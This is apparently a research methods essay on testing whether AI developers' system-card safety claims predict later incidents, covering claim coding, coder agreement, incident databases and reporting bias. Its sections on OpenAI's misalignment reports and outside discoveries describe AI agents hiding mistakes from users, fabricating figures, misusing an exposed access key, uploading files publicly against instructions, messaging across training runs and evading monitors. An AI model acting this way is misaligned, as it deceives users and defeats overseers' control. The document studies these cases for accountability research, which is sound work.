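Existing definitions of a claim are a little too narrow for this test. Samadi defines a safety claim as a statement that asserts or implies that something is acceptably safe, which leaves out warnings. Khuu and colleagues count statements about what a model can or can't do and about threats the developer has reduced, which leaves no obvious place for forecasts. A broader definition works better here, in which a claim is the smallest statement about a model's risks, test results or safeguards that could turn out right or wrong by itself. A sentence that reports a refusal rate and concludes that the safeguards are adequate therefore contains two claims.

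Splitting a card into separate statements matters because a card with a reassuring headline can still contain warnings in its details. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's card for the two Claude models by the Norwegian research centre Simula, cites a test by the UK's AI safety institute that the card itself reports. In that test, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and at handling self-harm risks. The reviewers complained that the card gave these findings little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. A coder using one label for the whole card might well choose "reassuring" and miss all three warnings.

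A simple count of claims would let the harm with the most claims dominate a release's score. Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims in the GPT-5 card, of which 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerned fairness. The researcher should therefore combine the claims about each harm before comparing releases.

Turning safety statements into data is slow. Two annotators read the GPT-5 card, then met with a third expert for about ten hours over three weeks to agree on the list of claims. At that rate, 200 releases would take about 2,000 hours of meetings.

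### Seven types of claim

| Type | What the developer says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | How the model behaved on a particular test | Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox in 3.1% of tasks |
| Capability-threshold decision | Whether the model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability | OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity |
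| Overall risk rating | How much risk there is, all things considered | Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" for Opus 5.5 |
| Safeguard claim | That some measure reduces a risk | OpenAI described better data filtering against leaks of personal information in GPT-5 |
| Forecast | How often something will happen after release | OpenAI estimated how often four GPT-5-series deployments would misbehave in ordinary use |
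| Commitment | What the developer will do | OpenAI promised to publish capability test results for major deployments |
| No statement | Nothing about the harm in question | A Hugging Face card whose risk section is the site's unfilled template |

Coders will most often confuse the threshold decision with the risk rating, although a model can be "Critical" in capability and still "low" in remaining risk. A forecast belongs in the data only if the developer had published it by release day, regardless of its accuracy. Commitments need their own type because later events show whether the developer kept them. Samadi used several scales from 0 to 4 to score OpenAI's promise to publish results. He gave it 3 for saying what it covers but only 2 for evidence about capabilities, because the promise didn't include the test methods OpenAI said it would disclose.

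"No statement" is also ambiguous, because a developer may have published nothing, left out one harm, withheld the details for security reasons or had nothing to report. Samadi removes a category from the score only when it doesn't apply, gives little or no credit for unreported work, and gives partial credit for a redaction that the developer explains. The White House study instead gave full marks for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-made images and audio to companies that made no such models. Largely for that reason, companies averaged 92.2% in this category. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

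A company recorded as disclosing nothing may still have made safety statements about some releases. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them. But at least two xAI models have public scores on the MASK honesty test, so a coder would have to check whether xAI had published those scores when it released the models.

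### Harm, direction, specificity and outside checks

Coders also record which harm each claim concerns. The categories must match those used for incidents so that a warning about fraud can be paired with a fraud incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from research, has seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. Rao and colleagues applied these domains to both model cards and incidents. The domains overlap, so a claim may need more than one.

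The direction of a claim is reassuring, warning or neutral. Many claims are reassuring only by comparison. Khuu and colleagues condensed the GPT-5 card into 22 requirements, nine of which compare the model with earlier ones. A model that hallucinates less than its predecessor may still hallucinate more than a competitor's model, so the coder should record what the developer compared it with.

Specificity measures how easily events could contradict a claim. A simple score gives one point each for naming a harm, a number, a condition and a time period. Without a period, a claim that harm will be rare can't be proven wrong by any particular date. Researchers have measured vagueness in companies' climate pledges on a similar principle. Rao and colleagues found developers warning that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which would score zero. Other developers named particular dialects,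 or images damaged by JPEG compression.

Coders should separately record whether outsiders can check each claim, since theory predicts that checkable claims will be more reliable. Three levels are enough: checkable by anyone with ordinary access, checkable only by an auditor with special access, and not checkable by anyone outside the company. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines a qualified auditor as one with expertise, independence from the developer and an established way of protecting sensitive information. It names national AI safety institutes and the testing organisation METR among the candidates.

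Two studies from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, suggest that ordinary outsiders can check only a minority of claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that only 21% were released with enough information to verify them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the setting where the developer ran it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

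Mahule's larger study rated 412 claims on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The published interval for the 38.1% figure, from 33.5% to 42.8%, is about what 412 unrelated claims would give. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and claims in the same document tend to share its strengths and faults, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

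Neither study reports how many claims were false. For the prediction test, these ratings are useful for sorting claims. If the checkable claims predict incidents better than the rest, penalties for lying may be helping to keep those claims truthful.

### One claim coded in full

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards applied in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The coded row would look like this:

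| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | The card covers this model |
| Type | Test result | It reports behaviour and draws no conclusion |
| Harm | Malicious use | The requests were malicious |
| Direction | Warning | The model refused less often than the others |
| Compared with | The other models in the test | "Lowest" has no meaning without them |
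| Specificity | 2 of 4 | It names a harm and a condition, but gives a rank instead of a rate, and no period |
| Outside check | Auditor only | Customers get the model with its production safeguards on |

At this stage, a coder should record the warning at full strength, even though real users will meet the model with its safeguards on. If the card also says that the safeguards block most malicious requests, that is a separate, reassuring claim with its own row. The incident data should then be used to test whether the safeguards offset the weakness.

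### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people can't agree on what a card claims, nobody can test whether the claim predicted anything. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, though two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time.

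Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for such luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In the White House study, the coders disagreed in 24.4% of cases. The final scores contain roughly as many yeses as noes, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 50% of cases. That gives an alpha of about 0.51, and a less even split would make it lower. Krippendorff's commonly used rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or above and draw only tentative conclusions from data between about 0.67 and 0.8. The researchers later settled every disagreement by discussion and published a justification for each score, so the final data may be better than this figure suggests. They blamed much of the disagreement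 on the vague wording of the commitments, and system cards can be just as vague.

Raw agreement is even more misleading when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 claims as warnings, with no overlap. They agree on 90 claims, yet alpha is slightly below zero because they agree on no warnings. If warnings are rare and informative, as cheap-talk theory suggests they could be, the researcher should report agreement on them separately.

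Random coding errors also tend to pull the likelihood ratio towards 1, so a carelessly coded study could wrongly find that safety statements don't predict incident reports.

### Using language models as coders

A language model can process thousands of cards, but people still have to check the output. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract risks from 2,672 Hugging Face cards and sort them into categories. They revised their instructions until the output matched human annotations, ran each classification three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. In samples of 50, GPT-4o's output matched human judgments on 90% of cards for extraction and 84% of risks for classification. Its accuracy was 83% on risks that the MIT repository's team had classified.

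Running the model three times removes some random variation, but it doesn't correct errors the model makes every time because it misunderstands a category. The sample of 50 is also small, so 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. The researchers later reviewed the whole catalog by hand and found under 1% of it misclassified. The gap between the two results probably arises because people who can see the model's answer will accept any defensible category. For a prediction test, the human coders should choose a category before they see the model's choice.

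The instructions also have to stay fixed once the real coding starts. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, uses a language-model auditor whose rubric was frozen on 16 July 2026. Any later change requires a new version and a fresh audit of the affected runs. Before the freeze, the benchmark's creators reread ten cases with the verdict "blocked", found that only three were genuine, and dropped the verdict. Researchers who code safety statements could make similar corrections on a pilot set of cards that they then leave out of the test.

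### Hiding the incidents from the coders

Coders must not know which releases later had incidents. Someone who knows that a model leaked private data may read "we continue to improve our privacy protections" as an admission, though the same sentence would look like routine reassurance on the card of a model with no incidents. A few dozen such judgements could create a link between statements and incidents that the documents don't contain.

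The GPT-5 study shows how easily researchers can know about a later incident report before they code a safety statement. Khuu and colleagues chose the GPT-5 system card partly because it was the last one OpenAI published before a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life. They then cited its passage on emotional dependency as a prime example of vagueness. The criticism may be fair, since the passage promises future research and offers no evidence. They were not testing prediction, so they had no reason to avoid knowing about the case. But anyone who used their codes to test prediction would have to consider whether the lawsuit had influenced the coding.

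Full blinding is difficult because anyone qualified to read a system card probably follows AI news. Researchers can remove the names of the model and developer, mix claims from different cards, and have separate people code the incidents. They can also ask coders afterwards to guess which model each claim was about. If the guesses are mostly right, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report this.

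Language models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. The training data of a model trained in late 2026 may include reports of a 2025 incident, and removing the product's name won't help if the model can identify the product from its benchmark scores. A model whose training data end before the release is safer, provided it has no web access. It may interpret the statements less accurately, so the researcher could run both models and closely check the claims on which they differ.

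### Developers' warnings and recorded harms

The AI Model Risk Catalog by Rao and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to turn developers' statements into data. From nearly 460,000 model cards, the researchers obtained 2,863 distinct risks. They compared all 37,401 mentions of risk, including repeats, with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
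|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which together account for about half the incidents. They wrote far less about deliberate misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Academic researchers' coverage matched the incidents more closely on misuse, which made up 17% of the risks they identified, but less closely on misinformation, which made up 6%.

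These figures can't show whether warnings predict incidents, because the researchers never matched a card to an incident involving the same model. Many of the incidents, such as a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray, have nothing to do with models on Hugging Face. A developer may also have written a warning only after reading about the harm.

Repeated text also distorts the comparison. Developers often build a new model from an existing one and may keep its risk section, so one team's paragraph about bias can be counted many times. Researchers studying releases should mark copied text and check whether the developer changed anything for the new model.

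### Whether company scores can stand in for claims

Coding every release takes a lot of work, and several groups already publish scores for whole companies. In the White House study, companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The scores reflect what companies had documented by the end of 2024, which isn't always what they had achieved. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

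*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of a yearly index of how much developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, while IBM scored 95, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Many indicators also cover topics such as training data and computing power, which have little to do with incidents.

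For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index concludes that reassuring talk from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from their companies' conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The panel reached this judgement without comparing statements with incidents.

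None of these scores can replace claims about single models. A company's grade is the same for every model it releases until the next edition, so it can't explain why one model had an incident and another didn't. Models from the same company can differ a great deal. Google DeepMind's C, for example, covers both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for both from independent tests by the safety start-up Gray Swan. Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to manipulate through prompt injection, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. On a different test, Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8% of cases.

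Using the safety index would also make the test partly circular. One of its six domains is current harms, and its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a military strike on a school. A grade that already reflects past incidents may predict future ones simply because companies that have had incidents keep having them, whatever they say about their models. The reviewers' individual grades are also confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far they agreed.

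Company scores are still useful as part of what the public knew on release day. A customer in September 2026 could look up Anthropic's C+ before opening the card for Opus 5.5, so the grade belongs in the public forecast that the card's claims must improve on.

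## Counting incidents

With the statements coded, the researcher needs the number of incidents that followed each release. Nobody knows that number. Researchers can count only the incidents that someone noticed and made public:

reported incidents = true incidents × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that someone detects an incident and discloses it. A developer that detects half of its incidents and discloses 80% of those has a reporting probability of 40%.

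Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year, and one discloses 80% of them while the other discloses 20%. The public sees eight incidents from the first developer and two from the second, so the more open company looks four times worse even though the two are equally safe. If the open developer instead had five incidents and the secretive one had 15, the public would see four and three, and the safer developer would still look worse.

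A count of zero reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. If a secretive developer has two incidents and each has a 20% chance of becoming public, there is a 64% chance that the public hears of neither.

Recording only whether a release had any reported incident can reduce the distortion, but only when incidents are common. If each developer has ten incidents, the open developer is almost certain to have at least one reported, and the secretive one has an 89% chance. If each has a single incident, the chances are 80% and 20%, so the fourfold gap remains.

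The amount of use matters too. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count mixes how often a system causes harm for a given amount of use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. The fuller formula is:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability

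The number of incident reports depends on exposure (how much people use a model, and with what access), how often that use causes harm, and how often the harm is reported. A safety statement is mostly a claim about how often use causes harm, so differences in exposure or reporting can make an accurate statement look wrong, or the reverse.

### News stories as raw material

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, anyone can submit a public report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Most contributors have submitted one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds each, and the most active are current or former editors. The number of incidents added each month therefore probably depends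 partly on how much time a few people have.

A chatbot's mistake reaches the database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and gets it into a public source, usually the news, and somebody then submits the story. A dramatic conversation with a teenager may well be recorded, but bad tax advice usually won't be, because the user may never find out that it was wrong. Since the editors began inviting the companies involved to respond, only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response, so the developer's own account of what went wrong is usually missing.

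AIAAIC, the other large collection, also relies on manual review. It defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", which excludes failures that stay secret. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, merged the two databases and found 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They warn that both databases define an incident as a single event and so miss harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking. A developer's warning about overreliance on its model could therefore be correct even if neither database recorded a matching incident.

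The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Li and colleagues left it out for both reasons. Automatic collection doesn't depend on volunteers' spare time, but it still depends on news coverage, and software may count two stories about one event as two incidents. For comparing individual releases, the hand-checked databases are the better starting point, and the OECD monitor can be used to find events they missed.

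Even the size of a single database is hard to establish. *From Incidents to Insights* used a copy of the AI Incident Database from March 2025 that held 962 incidents, whereas *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. The gap may come from late additions, duplicates that the second team removed afterwards, or both. Researchers who want their test to be repeatable should save the copy they used.

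### The rise from 149 to 362

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 count is about 2.4 times the 2023 count. Williams and Scurrell consider the figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. They also take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety.

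The first claim is very likely right, but the second doesn't follow from the counts. Suppose that between 2023 and 2025 the use of AI doubled and the reporting probability went from 10% to 12%. Reported incidents would then rise to 2.4 times their earlier number with no change in the risk per use. The counts could also rise without a change in risk if journalists covered chatbots more or editors cleared a backlog. Conversely, if the press lost interest in chatbot mistakes and the reporting probability fell, the risk per use could have risen faster than the counts suggest.

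If incidents rose because twice as many people used AI, roughly twice as many people got hurt, and a regulator should care about that. But testing safety statements requires comparing the risk of different models for the same use, and yearly incident totals don't measure that.

### What governments learn and the public doesn't

Mandatory reporting should raise the reporting probability and make it more equal between companies. Wei and Heim found that as of November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule of August 2023 requires companies to report "illegal content", which is a different thing from a safety incident. The Californian and European rules come closer to what a researcher needs:

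| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a frontier model's weights, or after developers lose control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly summaries from 2027, without names |
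| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law, involving a high-risk system | 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | No general duty to publish single reports |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No general duty to publish single reports |

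(A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.)

SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a chatbot that defames someone or invents a legal precedent would rarely trigger a report in California. An agent that uploads a customer's spreadsheet to the open internet probably wouldn't either, unless somebody got hurt.

The last column is the bigger problem for a test that compares releases, because California will combine the reports and remove the names before it publishes anything. Nobody outside the government will be able to match an incident to a system card. The totals could still help estimate the reporting probability. If the state counted 20 critical incidents in a year and the press had covered five of them, the probability would be roughly 25% for events of that severity.

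Keeping incident reports confidential can encourage people to submit them. Wei and Heim observe that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold companies accountable. They note that these aims tend to need opposite designs, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the confidential system that crews use to report safety problems. A similar reporting system for AI could greatly improve officials' knowledge of incidents without changing the public count.

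*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report's definition of an incident covers only events with consequences such as injury or property loss, whereas Wei and Heim's includes near misses. Two researchers using these different definitions could reach quite different totals for the same events, even if every event were reported.

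### OpenAI's misalignment reports

Developers also publish incidents themselves. OpenAI set rules for doing so in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, which came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so a case can qualify even if nobody was harmed. The framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish every odd output, so someone has to choose which ones to report.

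Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that employees who want to disclose a case and lose the argument can appeal to senior leadership. The reviewers put each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
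|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | No fixed limit |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can require it to hold back the details. The most important cases are likely to fall under the reporting track that has no deadline. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July would have fallen under it.

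The six reports give a good idea of what a public database of news stories misses:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote stray instructions into the summaries it keeps for itself during long tasks, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes to hide mistakes from the user.
- A model looking for earnings figures used an access key that someone had accidentally exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.
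- Models uploaded files to public hosting services on two occasions, once to have something to cite and once to run an image search.
- Models in separate training runs left each other messages in an internal software repository.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public site, despite instructions to use only local files.

Journalists were unlikely to come across most of the incidents OpenAI reported. OpenAI warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It also said they were neither a full list of known cases nor representative of the range or severity of what the framework covers (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

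One of the reports includes rates as well as incidents. OpenAI detected notes about hiding mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from training GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. These rates support a comparison between the models that the number of reports (one about Sol, one about an Astra-family model) cannot. They suggest that the behaviour was about eight times as common in Sol as in Astra, provided that the monitoring was equally good at catching it in both.

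OpenAI's six reports are hard to use as outcomes in a test of system cards because they don't describe incidents that followed a release. All six concern behaviour during training or evaluation, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. They belong in the record of what the public knew before later releases. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had sometimes held findings for a new model's system card. A card may therefore describe an old incident, and a coder who treats that description as a forecast will credit the developer with predicting something that had already happened.

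The framework will probably also raise OpenAI's incident count from September 2026 on, even if its models don't change. Researchers should treat that date as a break in the data and avoid comparing OpenAI's later releases with those of companies that have made no such commitment.

### Unpublished reviews and outside discoveries

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of events in which their models got around monitors and guardrails. Mother Jones repeated the figure in late September, citing an Axios story based on unnamed sources. Those sources said that most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm.

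That number can't be compared directly with the six published reports, because an event under review may turn out to be nothing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for software developers, says that a flag only means somebody should look at what the agent did, and that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Some of the events also come from tests that the companies designed to provoke misbehaviour. Still, even if only 1% of 20,000 events were real and worth reporting, that would be 200 cases, and the six published reports would cover 3% of them.

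Other events became public because outsiders found them. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Global News, citing Reuters, reports that company officials had known about it and chosen to say nothing. Outsiders were also the first to report an intrusion into RubyGems, a software-package service.

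OpenAI said that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Leaving out familiar behaviour makes sense for a company that wants to tell researchers something new, but it makes incidents hard to count. If a developer reports each kind of misbehaviour only once, a model that does the same thing a thousand times will look no worse than one that did it once.

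Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Four dates for each incident

An incident has up to four dates, and a researcher should record all of them. The event date is when the system did something wrong. The discovery date is when the developer or someone else found out. The notification date is when the developer told a regulator or the people affected. The publication date is when the public could first read about it.

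The dates are far apart in three of OpenAI's six cases. The discovery dates come from Mediafax and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded so that the model could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Use of an exposed access key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Stray instructions in an Astra-family model's summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 |

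OpenAI did not notice the uploaded file for about seven months, and the case was not published for nearly four more. OpenAI discovered the access key on the same day as the file, perhaps in a single search of old records. Several discoveries close together may therefore reflect a search rather than a rise in incidents.

Notification matters because the legal deadlines apply to it. SB 53 gives a company 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state, but sets no deadline for informing the public. A company can therefore meet every deadline while the incident stays out of researchers' data for years.

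An incident counts if its event date falls after the release and within the follow-up period, but a researcher can't see it until a report is published. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between event and report for 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. Delays for chatbot incidents may be longer or shorter. If delays followed an exponential curve with that average, a researcher who counted on the last day of a one-year follow-up would see only 59% of the incidents that would eventually be reported. Waiting another six months would raise the share to 86%.

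Without a waiting period before incidents are counted, recent models look safer than old ones because many of their incidents have not yet been reported. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, so a clean record in November is weak evidence that it is safe. Epidemiologists face the same delay with new infections and correct for it with nowcasting, which scales up recent counts to account for the share of reports that usually arrive late. Abraham and colleagues apply this method to AI incidents.

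### Working out which model was involved

Many published incidents drop out when a researcher tries to match them to releases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* could link 320 of its 1,130 incidents, or 28%, to companies on a list of 264 AI vendors, and those incidents involved 47 of those vendors. The other 810 include incidents involving companies outside the list as well as those where no company could be identified. The study matched incidents only to companies, and matching them to particular models loses more.

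News stories tend to name a product rather than a model. "ChatGPT" has run on many models, sometimes several at once, so the date of a conversation may only narrow down which model was involved. Other stories name only the business that used the model. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which used it. If an airline's chatbot misleads a passenger, the airline is the deployer, and the report may never mention who developed the model.

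Incidents are hardest to attribute when someone deliberately used the model to do harm. *From Incidents to Insights* found that incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes. Li and colleagues found that most incidents with generative AI harmed people other than the user, and someone whose voice has been cloned cannot know which program was used. The comparison with the AI Model Risk Catalog showed that malicious use makes up a large share of recorded incidents. A table organised by release will leave out much of it, so developers who warned about fraud will seem to have predicted harm that didn't happen.

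Security researchers often know which model failed because they were testing it, but whether their findings reach anyone depends partly on the vendor. Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and the policies that discussed jailbreaks or hallucinations usually treated them as out of scope.

Researchers can grade how firmly each incident is linked to a model. The report may name the model, the researcher may infer it from the product and the date, or only the company may be known. Running the test with the named models first, and then adding the inferred ones, shows whether the result depends on the inferences. When only the company is known, spreading the incident evenly over its models is worse than leaving it out, because this makes the models look more alike and the test is meant to find differences between them.

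### Duplicates and severity

The March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database linked 4,743 reports to 962 incidents, an average of about five per incident, with a range of one to 58. Counting reports therefore measures press attention. Merging two databases can also cause double counting, since the same event may have a different title and date in each.

It can also be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. The 17,000 posts on the German wiki could be one incident or 17,000. OpenAI treated 27 altered summaries as one case. A workable rule is to count one incident for each combination of release, cause and continuous episode. Under this rule, the wiki posts are a single incident if one model was responsible. If two models share a flaw and both cause harm, each gets an incident, because the developer could have warned about the flaw in each model's system card. Researchers have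 to choose their counting rule before they look at the safety statements.

Incidents should be graded by severity, since a stray upload and a death shouldn't count equally. A researcher can start with Wei and Heim's distinction between near misses and events that caused harm, then divide the harmful events by how many people were affected and how badly. Li and colleagues recorded up to two harms for each incident and assumed the worst where the facts were unclear. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. That approach works for a catalogue of possible harms, but in a test of prediction it would inflate the severity of poorly documented incidents, so confirmed and alleged harm should have separate columns.

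A company's own priority levels are no substitute for a measure of harm. According to Mediafax, OpenAI now gives P0, its highest priority, to cases like the spreadsheet that agents shared through a public site. No one is known to have been harmed by that upload. The level reflects how seriously the company takes a failure of control, which may be the right way for a monitoring team to set priorities.

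Severity also affects which incidents become public. Abraham and colleagues note that a database built on media reports under-represents minor events. A death is hard for any company to keep quiet, so researchers have a reason to run the test on serious incidents alone. If the open developer discloses 95% of its serious incidents and the secretive one 75%, the open one looks about 1.3 times worse instead of four times. Restricting the test this way leaves a much smaller sample, so it makes sense to report the results for all incidents as well.

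### Exposure when usage is secret

Suppose one model has 12 reported incidents and 300 million users, and another has three incidents and 10 million users. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second's rate is 7.5 times as high, at 0.3 per million users compared with 0.04. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows the number of users. User counts are also a crude measure, because an agent that can send email and delete files has more ways to cause an incident in an hour than a chatbot has.

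Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report the miles they drive. They had no data this good for deepfakes, so they added up the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given the eight most popular deepfake projects on GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. The result tracks interest among programmers, but nobody knows how closely that follows the number of deepfakes people make.

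Website visits, app downloads and, for models that anyone may download, download counts could serve as substitutes for data on AI model usage. None of these measures distinguishes a student's question from a company's automated workflow. Since the true figure is unknown, it makes sense to try a range of estimates. If the smaller model in the example had between 5 million and 40 million users, its rate would lie between 0.6 and 0.075 per million, still above the larger model's 0.04. If it had 100 million users, its rate would be lower than the larger model's.

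Developers could solve much of this by publishing a rough usage range for each model, such as "10 to 50 million weekly users", which would reveal little that competitors can't already guess.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the more fish the lake must hold. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate missing incidents from two incomplete lists:

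estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both

If database A has 60 incidents, database B has 50, and 30 appear in both, then A contains 60% of the incidents in B. If A also contains 60% of all incidents, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two databases together contain 80 different incidents, so an estimated 20 are missing from both.

The method rests on four assumptions, and AI incidents strain all of them:

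- Both lists cover the same set of events, with the same definition and period.
- The researcher can tell when two entries describe the same event. If ten of the 30 matches go unrecognised, the estimate jumps from 100 to 150.
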